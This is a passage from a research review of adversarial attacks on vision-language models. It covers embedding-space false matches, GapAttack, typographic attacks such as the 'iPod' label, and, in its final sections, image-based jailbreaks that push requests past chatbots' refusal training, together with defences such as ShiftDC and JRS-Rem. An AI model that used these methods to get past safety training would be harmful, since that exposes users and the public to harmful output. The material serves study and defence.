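Here Δ*v* is the change in the patch vectors, Δ*m* is the change in the projected vectors, and σ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest factor by which *W* can scale a vector. If σ<sub>min</sub> is above zero, the projection cannot cancel the perturbation. The bound applies only to the language model's input, so experiments are needed to determine whether its answer changes.

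Mei and colleagues tested budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Their attack reduced captioning scores by up to 94.5% and question-answering accuracy by up to 75.7%, and it took an eighth of the time of an established attack on the whole model. The same altered image worked against both tasks, whereas images made by attacking the output for one task did little damage to the other.

Attackers who do not know the target's encoder save less computation, because they usually run every step through several surrogate encoders. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) reports that such attacks reach diminishing returns at around 300 steps but still improve somewhat even after 1,000.

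### Does reaching the target embedding guarantee a false answer?

An embedding attack can achieve its objective of bringing embeddings close together without producing the false answer. Zhang, Jha and colleagues criticised earlier work for measuring success by closeness alone. They argued that an attack on an image generator succeeds only if the generated picture shows the target.

Results from Dou and colleagues support this. In their tiger test, they moved the photos' embeddings directly towards the sentence's embedding. Raising the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.96, but the share of generated pictures that a classifier labelled as a tiger rose only from 48% to 57%.

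Sawai and Zhou separate downstream tasks that rank from tasks that generate. Classification and search rank a fixed list of candidates by similarity to the image. With *z* for the image's embedding, $c_t$ for the target candidate and $c_j$ for the others, the attack succeeds if

$$\langle z,c_t\rangle>\max_{j\neq t}\langle z,c_j\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which here equals the cosine similarity. If the attacker's target is one of the candidates, getting close enough to it guarantees success. For example, if the nearest rival is 60 degrees from the target, any embedding within 30 degrees of the target is closer to it than to any rival. Much weaker matches are usually enough, because true matches are weak too, as the results for Adversarial Illusions showed.

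Attacking the embedding does not guarantee a particular output when the target is not on the list of candidates. Suppose an attacker alters an image so that its embedding moves towards that of the words "a photo of a tiger", then uses the image to search a collection of photos. The search will return a tiger only if a tiger photo is the candidate closest to the altered image, and being close to the words does not ensure that.

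A captioner or an image generator uses a network trained on real embeddings to turn an embedding into words or pixels, rather than choosing from a list of candidates. An attack can move an image to a part of the space with few or no real embeddings, where the network's output is hard to predict from its training. Sawai and Zhou tested captions at increasing levels of similarity between the image and the target text, and found that past a certain point, more similarity made the false caption less likely.

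### GapAttack: controlling the position along the modality gap

Sawai and Zhou suspected that alignment with a text was dragging images out of the region where image embeddings normally lie. Their attack, GapAttack, published in November 2026, adds a term to counter this. The term depends on the modality axis, which runs from the centre of the image embeddings to the centre of the text embeddings. The vector ĝ has length 1 and points along this axis. With *z* for the altered image's embedding and *v* for the target text's, the attack maximises

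$$\langle z,v\rangle+\lambda\,\langle v-z,\hat g\rangle$$

The first term is the similarity to the target. The second grows as the image moves along the axis away from the text side. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary alignment attack.

Because *v* is fixed, the formula equals ⟨*z*, *v* − λĝ⟩ plus a constant, so GapAttack is an alignment attack with a corrected target, the text's embedding shifted by λ towards the images. The correction limits how closely the image can match the text. If λ is 0.5 and the text's embedding has a component of 0.5 along the axis, subtracting 0.5ĝ removes that component and leaves a vector 30 degrees from the original. An image that matches the corrected target perfectly then has a similarity of 0.87 to the text. This is the lowest similarity a perfect match can have when λ is 0.5, and the lowest is 0.92 when λ is 0.4.

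The team chose λ without looking at the output of any downstream task. Unaltered images occupy a narrow band along the axis. On OpenCLIP, the standard deviation of their positions is 5.3% of the distance between the two centres. The team looked for the λ at which altered images that had reached a similarity of 0.5 to the target had the same average position as unaltered images. This gave a λ of 0.5 for OpenCLIP and 0.4 for ImageBind.

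The main test used OpenCLIP, 350 ImageNet photos and a random wrong label for each photo. The captioner, ClipCap, uses a small network to convert the embedding into ten vectors, and the language model GPT-2 generates a caption from them. A caption again counted as a success if the target was among its ten best-matching labels. Captions of unaltered photos met this standard 2.0% of the time.

GapAttack succeeded on 57.4% of captions, compared with 44.0% for alignment alone. Both attacks succeeded on 100% of classifications, so a test limited to classification would have shown no difference. With a version of ClipCap trained on other data, the captioning rates were 64.9% for GapAttack and 55.7% for alignment alone. Replacing the modality axis with a random direction reduced GapAttack's rate to 37.1% on the first captioner and 48.6% on the second, both worse than alignment alone. The gain therefore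 depends on the direction, and adding a second term is not enough to produce it.

The advantage is smaller in other comparisons. In each of four captioning tests, GapAttack beat the strongest of three earlier attacks, by 1.0 to 9.2 percentage points. These are best-case figures for every attack, because the team measured success at several levels of similarity and reported each attack's highest rate. An attacker who cannot see the captions would not know at which level to stop.

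The ImageBind results, which come from 100 photos, don't have this problem because the two attacks were compared at the same levels. In the retrieval test, the altered image was used to search 1,000 real photos, one per label, and the attack succeeded if the target's photo ranked first. For generated pictures, the attack succeeded if the target was among a classifier's top ten labels.

| Similarity to target text | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
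|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, alignment alone | 22% | 38% | 44% | 48% | 45% |
| Captions, GapAttack | 24% | 47% | 49% | 51% | 56% |
| Generated pictures, alignment alone | 24% | 57% | 69% | 80% | 81% |
| Generated pictures, GapAttack | 30% | 60% | 82% | 84% | 90% |
| Retrieval, alignment alone | 14% | 43% | 44% | 50% | 62% |
| Retrieval, GapAttack | 17% | 31% | 45% | 51% | 53% |

GapAttack did better at every level for captions and pictures, though some of the differences are only two or three photos. For retrieval, it did better at three of the nine levels tested, worse at five and the same at one. At the 0.9 level, it succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 57% for alignment alone. The corrected target probably explains this low rate, because with λ = 0.4 a similarity of 0.9 is close to the maximum that some images could reach even with no limit on the perturbation.

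The geometry may explain why the added term does not reliably improve retrieval, but not the losses of 9 and 12 points in the table. All the candidates in the retrieval test are images, so they have similar positions along the modality axis. Moving the query along that axis changes its similarity to each of them by about the same amount, which largely preserves their order. A captioner does not rank candidates, so the same movement can change its caption.

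The team trained another captioner on text embeddings alone and attacked it with images placed on either side of the gap. Images on the image side succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for those on the text side. If captioners worked best on the kind of embedding they were trained on, the text side should have had the higher rate. Position along the axis clearly affects captioning, but the reason is uncertain.

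All these tests allowed a large perturbation of 32/255, about an eighth of each pixel value's range and twice the largest budget in the main Adversarial Illusions tests. They also covered only two encoders. It is not known whether the added term still helps at 8/255 or less.

### Attacks that work on one task and fail on another

Attackers target the embedding in the hope that damage to a shared encoder will spread to everything built on it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the Task Gap* with CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector that starts from CLIP's weights. They used untargeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 and measured success as the percentage by which each task's score fell.

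| Attack | Fall in CLIP's retrieval score | Fall in DenseCLIP's detection score |
|---|---|---|
| On CLIP | 99.8% | 15.8% |
| On DenseCLIP | 9.0% | 100% |
| On both at once | 15.7% | 100% |
| On DenseCLIP, then on CLIP | 99.5% | 78.8% |

Attacking CLIP destroyed its ability to match images with captions but left the detector mostly intact. Attacking the detector had the opposite effect. Optimising for both at once did not solve this, because the gradients for the two models often pointed in different directions and the detector's dominated.

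The team's own method, in the last row, splits the budget, using 6/255 on the detector first and then 2/255 on CLIP. When the same split was applied in the reverse order, retrieval fell by only 14.5%, because the larger perturbation for the detector overrode the smaller one for CLIP. The paper reports the method's effect on detection as 78.8% in two places and 89.8% in another.

The experiment shows that an attack that harms CLIP need not harm a model derived from it. It does not isolate the effect of the task, because training DenseCLIP for detection also changed its encoder. The attack on the original CLIP may have failed partly because the detector no longer used quite the same embeddings.

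*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) compares two internal objectives on the same encoders. The first pushes an image's embedding away from its original position. The second disrupts attention, the mechanism that determines how much each patch of the image draws on the others. Both are embedding attacks because neither involves the final answer.

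The first objective did more damage to image-text matching. With a budget of 2/255, it kept every correct caption out of CLIP's top ten for 97.4% of Flickr30K photos, compared with 74.8% for the attention objective. The attention objective did more damage to tasks that depend on where things are in the image. The table gives results at 8/255 for captioning, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and depth estimation. Lower scores mean more damage in the first two rows, and higher errors mean more damage in the third.

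| Task | Unaltered images | Embedding objective | Attention objective | Output attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning score | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 | Not tested |
| Segmentation score | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Depth error | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 2.74 |

On segmentation, the attention objective did as much damage as attacking the output directly, but on depth estimation the output attack caused about twice the error. An attacker who cares about only one task and has full access to the model for it may therefore still do better by attacking the output.

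Silva and colleagues also tried Co-Attack and SGA, the two attacks that push photos away from their captions. Both nearly always made CLIP's retrieval fail, but they lowered the captioning score only from 1.29 to 0.98 and 0.88, respectively. The likely explanation, based on the calculation by Mei and colleagues, is that both attacks target the single vector that CLIP compares with text, while BLIP-2, the captioner in this test, works from the patches.

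### How surveys classify these attacks

The two surveys from 2026 classify attacks by other criteria. Jain and colleagues group them by what the attacker wants to damage: the accuracy of the model's answers, its safety rules, its ability to follow the user's instructions, or its training. They classify the attacker's access separately. Adversarial Illusions falls into the first group, in a subgroup they call "representation and fusion exploits".

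Li and colleagues classify attacks by where in the system the damage arises. The first class covers attacks that corrupt one input and let the error spread. The second covers misalignment attacks, which can be untargeted or targeted. The third covers attacks that use inputs that are harmless on their own but harmful when combined.

Neither classification scheme separates embedding attacks from output attacks. The method Jailbreak in Pieces combines the two by moving an image's embedding close to that of harmful content so that a chatbot will give a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. Jain and colleagues discuss it as an attack on accuracy and also list it as an attack on safety, and Li and colleagues put it in both their first and second classes.

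Li and colleagues also place the attack by Qi, Huang and colleagues in those two classes. They list it with Adversarial Illusions under targeted misalignment, even though the Qi and Huang attack optimises the model's text and Adversarial Illusions never uses it. This grouping makes sense for a survey of harms, since both attacks make the model misinterpret an image. It is less helpful for working out which parts of a system an attacker needs or which other tasks the same image might disrupt.

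Jain and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and assign each attack to a group by its main goal. Stating what an attack optimises separately from what it is meant to achieve removes most of the ambiguity. Zini and colleagues, for instance, optimise the distance between two embeddings but count an attack as successful only if the model's description changes. The distinction disappears when the embedding is the product, as with Amazon's Titan encoder, whose customers receive a vector and build their own downstream tasks on it.

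## Why do encoders accept false matches?

To create a false match, an attacker needs tiny pixel changes to have a large effect on the embedding. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that researchers still disagree about why such small changes have this effect. Several explanations apply to vision-language encoders, and more than one may be right. Researchers have tested only one of them, which concerns written words in images, by removing the suspected cause from an encoder. The others rest on mathematics, experiments with simpler models, or their fit with attack results.

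### Small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a perturbation works because many tiny changes add up. They started with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a score, $w\cdot x$. A perturbation η changes the score by $w\cdot\eta$. The best an attacker can do within a budget ε is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε:

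$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\eta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,n\,m$$

Here *n* is the number of pixel values and *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. A larger image therefore gives the attacker more pixel changes to add up.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, an attacker with a budget of 1/255 can shift the score by 150,528/255 × *m*, or 590*m*. With a budget of 16/255, the shift is 9,445*m*. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has size *m* and each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical shift is (√150,528)/255 × *m*, or 1.5*m*. The attack moves the score 388 times as far.

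Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also trained a deeper network on digits with random noise added, but it still misread 86–90% of attacked digits, about the same as a network trained without noise (89.4%). Training on attacked digits cut this error rate to 17.9%.

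The formula overstates the damage to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one with a penalty based on the sum of its first-layer weights, and even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong for it to learn its training data. But the same kind of network trained well on images attacked at ε = 0.25.

Cosine similarity also cannot exceed 1, while a linear score has no upper limit. In the Adversarial Illusions tests on ImageBind, a budget of 1/255 raised the similarity to the false label from 0.09 to 0.57. A linear model with an average weight of 0.48/590, or 0.0008, would produce the same rise. At 16/255, that model predicts a rise of 7.7, but the measured similarity was 0.96.

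*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks behave linearly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper's method finds exactly where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one piece to the next. Ordinary images and their attacked versions lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more pieces than a random direction.

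This rules out the idea that a network behaves as a single linear function around each image, but accumulation is still possible because an attack with many steps can add up small effects along a curved path. Accumulation fits the attack results for vision-language encoders, but the evidence for it comes mainly from simpler image classifiers.

### True matches set a low bar

As the attacks on classification showed, a weak false match is often enough because true matches are weak too. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how much room this leaves with a margin, the image's similarity to its true text minus its similarity to the nearest wrong one:

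$$m(x)=\langle f(x),t_{\text{true}}\rangle-\max_{j\neq\text{true}}\langle f(x),t_j\rangle$$

For the dog photo in the earlier example, the margin is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. An untargeted attack succeeds once it removes that margin. According to the paper, the margin often collapses or turns negative under small perturbations.

Such loose matches are good enough for ordinary use because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity in 1,024 dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√1,024, or about 0.03. ImageBind's organic alignment for photos, 0.29, is about nine standard deviations above that average. Real embeddings are not random directions, but the comparison shows how a true pair can stand out while still being 73 degrees apart. Once a pair stands out, the contrastive loss does little to pull it closer together.

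An attacker can move an altered photo much closer to a caption in embedding space than any genuine photo gets. When Sawai and Zhou ran GapAttack on OpenCLIP and ImageBind, a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the target (an angle of 60 degrees) was enough for every altered photo to receive the false label from a set of 1,000 labels.

The low similarity of true pairs explains why small perturbations are enough to make false matches, but not why false matches are possible at all. If ImageBind's true pairs had a similarity of 0.8, false matches made with a perturbation of 1/255, which reach 0.57, would probably fail, but those made with 16/255, which reach 0.96, would probably still succeed. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to train two encoders that differ only in how similar their true pairs are, then attack both. Without such a test, the explanation rests on geometry and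 on its fit with the attack results.

### Very different images can share an embedding

In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) showed that the distance between two images' embeddings can be a poor guide to how different the images look. They altered a photo of a strawberry in three ways that people could not see, and ImageBind gave the three versions very different embeddings. They also altered photos of a strawberry and a cauliflower so that both had nearly the same embedding as a single text.

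The method uses gradient descent to minimise half the squared distance between the embeddings of the photo and the target text. For embeddings of length 1, this is the same loss as in Adversarial Illusions. Optimisation took about 8,000 steps with a large step size and 40,000 with a small one. The team set no limit on the size of the perturbation and measured it afterwards.

The targets were 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The team aligned ImageNet photos with every comment, then had ImageBind choose the text that best matched each altered photo. An attack succeeded if ImageBind chose the target comment.

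| Length of comment | Number of comments | Success rate | Average of the largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 68 | 100% | 0.09 (about 23/255) |
| 2 tokens | 332 | 100% | 0.07 (about 18/255) |
| 3 tokens | 592 | 100% | 0.03 (about 8/255) |

The test supports a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, which refers to aligning "any text to any image". The comments were very short and all of one type. The attacker had full access to ImageBind, the same model used to judge the results. The test was also easy to pass, because the altered photos were closer to their target comments than any two comments were to each other. The team also tried longer comments, other models and photos from MSCOCO, but for these the paper reports only example images and measures of image quality, not success rates. The test didn't include a captioner or image generator, so the 100% applies only to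 choosing from a list.

Counting dimensions helps explain why such different images can share an embedding. ImageBind turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers, so the attacker has 147 adjustable values for every number in the embedding. Near any image, there must be at least 149,504 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the embedding almost unchanged. Many images therefore have to share each embedding, and they need not look alike. But the count does not show that an image close to a given photo will have the embedding the attacker wants. That also depends on how strongly the embedding responds to the accumulated effect of many small pixel changes.

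Salman and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which has been tested directly. The first is that ImageBind uses transformers, a type of network whose design doesn't require inputs with similar embeddings to have similar content. Transformers are unlikely to be the whole cause, because AudioCLIP, whose image encoder is an older type of network called a ResNet, accepted 90% of false matches at 1/255 in the Adversarial Illusions tests. The second suggested cause, which would apply to both kinds of network, is that even the largest datasets cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The team also noticed that random noise changes the label of an altered photo much more easily than that of the original, which suggests that false matches occupy small regions of that space that training images seldom reach.

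### What the modality gap does to robustness

The modality gap is a possible cause because it keeps the embeddings of even true image-text pairs apart. Chowers and colleagues proved how a gap can form and how it affects robustness, but their proofs rely on assumptions that real encoders only approximately meet.

During training, the contrastive loss pulls each caption's embedding towards its own image and pushes it away from the other images. If the images and captions start as two tight clusters, far apart, the push is stronger than the pull for captions on the side nearest the images and weaker for those on the far side. This flattens the caption cluster along the line between the two clusters, and the image cluster flattens in the same way. Once both are flat and the encoders match images and captions almost one to one, the push and pull cancel along that line. Training then aligns the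 pairs in every other direction but leaves the gap between the clusters in place.

The resulting gap is perpendicular to the differences among captions and to those among images. Moving all the captions along the gap therefore changes their squared distances to any given image by the same amount, so the nearest caption stays the same. Closing the gap this way does not affect the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

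However, it does affect what happens when random noise disturbs the embeddings. Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that an image's nearest caption stays the same after noise is added to the caption embeddings. For two captions, let *w* be the difference between their embeddings, and let *y* be the image's position measured from the midpoint between them. The image keeps its label if

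$$w\cdot y+\eta\cdot y>0$$

Here η is the noise in *w*, and σ is the strength of that noise. The first term is the true caption's lead, which doesn't change when the gap closes. The second term has a standard deviation of √2σ‖*y*‖, so it shrinks as the image gets closer to the captions.

In the dog example, the lead is 0.10. If the captions "a dog" and "a cat" have a similarity of 0.5, the photo is 1.12 from their midpoint, and with σ = 0.05 the label changes about 10% of the time. Closing a gap of 0.82, the length measured in CLIP, reduces that distance to 0.76, and the label then changes about 3% of the time.

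Chowers and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on several CLIP-type models. As they closed the gap, the models' labels and answers to questions about images changed less under random noise, and accuracy without noise stayed the same. Quantisation, which stores each number less precisely, also did less damage. Closing the gap improved accuracy when answers were reworded, even though rewording causes a systematic shift in the embeddings, which the theorem does not cover.

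None of these experiments used adversarial images, and there is little mathematical reason to expect the shift to protect against them. The shift does not change any image's nearest caption, so if a system that ranks captions wrongly matches an image to "a bridge", it will make the same mistake with or without the gap.

For captioners, the gap may offer some protection against attacks that move an image across it, so closing it might help the attacker. When Sawai and Zhou placed altered images on the text side of the gap instead of the image side, the attack's success rate fell from 57.4% to 36.0% on one captioner trained on image embeddings and from 64.9% to 38.6% on another. This is an inference, and a real test would attack encoders trained to have little or no gap.

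Adversarial examples can exist without a modality gap. The digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had no text embeddings, and so no such gap, yet perturbed images fooled it almost every time.

### Written words count as evidence

Some false matches do not need a computed perturbation. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that some individual units inside CLIP, known as neurons, respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to a photo of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and activating it made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

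OpenAI used the term "typographic attacks" for attacks that exploit CLIP's ability to read text in images, and noted that they require only pen and paper. In the best-known example, its researchers taped a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than in its correct answer for the unlabelled apple.

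The image encoder learns some of what written words mean, as well as how they look. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compared CLIP's embeddings of pictures of words, after subtracting what all such pictures have in common. The nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation". The team found no examples of CLIP capturing the meaning of words in non-Latin scripts.

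Encoders learn to read text in images as a side effect of training on internet images and captions. A photo of a shop sign often has a caption that repeats the sign, so reading helps the encoder find the right caption. If an encoder matches a photo of an apple labeled "iPod" to the word "iPod", whether that is an error depends partly on the choices it was given. The photo does contain the word, and a list of single object names has no entry for a labeled apple.

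*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to particular parts of the encoder. In the versions of CLIP the team studied, an extra vector called the class token gathers information from the image's patches and becomes the image's embedding. In each layer, several attention heads control which patches it draws on. The team wrote a wrong label on each photo, then trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers recovered the word more than 99% of the time.

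To find the attention heads that make typographic attacks work, researchers added text at the bottom of 10,000 photos and measured how much of each head's attention to the image patches went to the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, stood out for their attention to the text. The attack weakened when the researchers reduced these heads' attention to the patches and grew stronger when they increased it. This is direct evidence that the heads carry the written word into the embedding.

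The repair blocks these heads from writing to the class token and requires no retraining. The team tried the heads in order of their attention to text, kept the blocks that improved accuracy on photos with written labels, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photos fell by a full percentage point. They blocked at most 10.1% of the heads. Across five sizes of OpenCLIP, accuracy on ImageNet photos with a wrong label written on them rose from 46.7–61.9% to 66.8–78.6%. That was 6 to 14 points below the repaired models' accuracy on photos without written labels, so blocking the heads removes much of the effect but not all. The largest loss on ordinary photos was 1.74 points, on a test of aircraft types.

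The team also tested a model that classifies skin lesions. Written labels lowered its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22%, and the repair recovered up to 19.3%.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues found word-reading heads in another way, without labelled photos. They broke each head's output into simple features and looked at the images that activated each one. Images that activate an object feature resemble one another, while those that activate a word feature have little in common except the text, so a head with many word features probably reads text. The table shows average accuracy over five models, on ordinary photos and on three collections of photos with misleading text.

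| Method | Ordinary photos | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads found from features | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Same heads, blocked only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

Two different methods of finding the heads each led to a working repair, which strengthens the case that a limited set of heads is responsible. Blocking those heads only when they are unusually active nearly eliminates the loss of performance on ordinary photos but somewhat reduces protection.

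Both repairs act on the class token, but LLaVA and similar systems use the patch vectors, which can still carry the written word to the language model. Hufe and colleagues therefore caution that these systems may not benefit. They did not test an adaptive attack, arguing that written words cannot be optimised by following a gradient. An attacker could still try different words, fonts and positions until one worked.

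An encoder's ability to read words does not explain why the other attacks work, because their faint perturbations add no legible text. *Pixels still beat text* tried both kinds of attack on CLIP and found that altering pixels alone easily changed its labels for small photos. Researchers traced one source of false matches to the word-reading heads and largely removed it by blocking them. Neither study tested whether the same repair makes an encoder harder to fool with an invisible perturbation.

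## What does it mean to push an image into a harmful region?

A false match links an image to one unrelated thing, such as a bridge. An attacker can also push an image into the harmful region, the whole part of the representation space where inputs with harmful meaning lie. The usual purpose is to jailbreak a chatbot, that is, to make it answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse.

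Researchers locate the region by measurement. They give a model harmful and harmless inputs, record its internal vectors (activations) at a chosen layer, and check whether the two groups separate. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell the groups apart. Another uses the groups' centres. If μ<sub>0</sub> is the centre of the harmless inputs and μ<sub>1</sub> that of the harmful ones, an input with activation *h* has the position

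$$p(h)=\frac{(h-\mu_0)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2}$$

which is 0 at the harmless centre and 1 at the harmful one. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies such a scale, built from text requests, to requests to locate things in images. Harmful requests of this kind averaged only 0.08 on the model VisionReasoner-7B and 0.23 on Qwen3-VL-8B. Fine-tuning raised them to 0.49 and 0.56, while harmless requests rose only from 0.04 to 0.11 and from 0.15 to 0.25.

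A chatbot that reads images has at least two harmful regions. One is the area around the embeddings of harmful pictures in the image encoder. Another is the side of the language model's space where refused requests usually fall. The simplest jailbreak uses an image that enters the encoder's region while the request as a whole stays outside the language model's region. An attacker can also do the reverse by making a harmful image look harmless to moderation software.

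### Jailbreak in Pieces

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) first proposed this approach in *Jailbreak in Pieces*. Their attack starts from a harmless-looking image and needs access to CLIP's encoder but not to the language model. Jain and colleagues describe a more general version, in which the attacker pushes the combined representation of image and text into a "malicious" region.

Shayegani's team compared four kinds of target: a sentence, a picture of written words, a picture of the subject, and a picture with both. Three people judged whether the answers were harmful. With the three kinds of picture, the attack succeeded 85–87% of the time on LLaVA and 60–63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, but with sentences it succeeded less than 1% of the time on both. Both models date from 2023, so little can be inferred from these rates about current ones.

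The team suspected that the modality gap was the cause, the same problem that led Dou and colleagues to use generated images instead of sentences as targets. The gap is probably only part of the reason, because images pulled towards sentences often did mislead Sawai and Zhou's captioner. That captioner works from a single vector, whereas LLaVA works from patch vectors, and a sentence provides no target for those.

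### Why safety training on text can miss images

Language models learn refusal mostly from text, and developers often attach the image encoder afterwards. According to *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), an image and a text with the same meaning can have poorly matched activations in the layers that trigger refusals. Adding the text's activations to the image's made models safer.

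*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test in which 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% were safe when the image did.

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten recent models for neurons that produce refusals. They replaced the activations of individual neurons with their average for safe requests and measured whether the model became less likely to refuse. For harmful text, they found 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. For harmful images paired with a neutral question, they found 0 to 9. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful text by an average of 43 percentage points and refusals of harmful images by 20, so the models rely partly on the text neurons to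 refuse harmful images too. Disabling the image neurons had no consistent effect.

Words inside images partly reactivate that mechanism. When asked the neutral question, the ten models refused 10–93% of harmful pictures but 61–100% of images containing the harmful request as text.

### How an image shifts the internal judgement of safety

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, measured what changes inside a model when an image replaces text. They took requests with images and made a second version of each, replacing the image with a caption. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, probes classified requests as harmful or harmless with about 90% accuracy when trained and tested on the caption versions, and about 65% when trained and tested on the image versions.

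When the team applied the text-trained probe to requests with images, the probe labelled about 95% of the harmless requests "safe", but also about 70% of the harmful ones. The images had moved the activations towards the harmless side.

The team then compared that shift with a safety direction, which is the average activation for harmless text minus the average for harmful text. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Even blank images moved harmful requests towards the harmless side, so the shift does not depend entirely on what the picture shows.

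Newer models seem much less prone to this when the text is openly harmful. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and found that adding a harmful image to a harmful text request changed the refusal rate by 5 percentage points or less on seven of them. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate rose from 97.0% to 98.1%. The largest fall, from 90.7% to 76.9%, was on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tests used requests that models usually refuse as text, so the result may not hold for borderline cases.

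### Repairs that shift it back

An early repair, CMRM, came from *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024). It pulls the activations of a request with an image back towards those of text alone, which risks discarding what the model has learned from the picture. Zou's team designed their own repair, ShiftDC, to remove only the part of the shift that concerns safety. With $x_{\text{img}}$ for the activation with the image, $x_{\text{cap}}$ for the activation with a caption instead, and *s* for the safety direction, the corrected activation is

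$$\hat{x}=x_{\text{img}}-\frac{(x_{\text{img}}-x_{\text{cap}})\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with *s* gives $\hat{x}\cdot s=x_{\text{cap}}\cdot s$, so the corrected request has the same position along the safety direction as the caption version. Its components perpendicular to that direction don't change. If the caption version sits at 0.9 on the scale from harmless to harmful and the image version at 0.3, the repair moves the image version to 0.9. The repair can't help if the caption leaves out the hazard, or if the model would have answered the text version anyway.

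On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC cut the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images, from 70.5% to 43.6% for images that combined pictures and written words. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. The model already answered 49.2% of the requests as plain text, so ShiftDC only made it about as safe as its language model, which was not very safe. Zou and colleagues found that ShiftDC barely reduced ordinary performance. Across four models, the largest drop on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, was from 40.9 to 39.7. Each answer takes longer because the system must first write a caption.

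Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a different account in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They kept the text openly harmful and found three separable groups of activations: those for harmless requests, for harmful requests that the model refused, and for harmful requests that it answered. If the model had represented the answered requests as harmless, their activations should have fallen among those for the harmless requests. The team concludes that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

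They also point to safety warnings in many of the harmful answers, but this evidence is weaker because their list of warning phrases includes generic ones such as "please note that". Both accounts may be right, since Zou's team studied requests in which the harmful content was in the image.

Wei's repair, JRS-Rem, uses the direction from the average refused request to the average answered one. It measures how the image shifts each request relative to the same text without an image, and removes the part of the shift along that direction if the cosine similarity between the direction and the whole shift exceeds 0.2. The table gives Wei's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. HADES is another set of harmful requests, and an attack counts as successful if at least two of three automatic judges rated the answer harmful. Higher scores on MM-Vet and MME mean better ordinary performance.

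| Repair | Attack success, HADES | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 32.1 | 1,755 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 15.3 | 680 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 30.0 | 1,573 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 31.6 | 1,755 |

CMRM's losses show how much useful information the shift as a whole carries. ShiftDC lost about 10% on MME, which contradicts the original paper's report of no loss. JRS-Rem did best, though it had less to fix in newer models. With JRS-Rem, the share of HADES requests that Qwen3-VL-8B answered fell from 2.4% to 0.9%, and the model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 86.8% to 85.3%.

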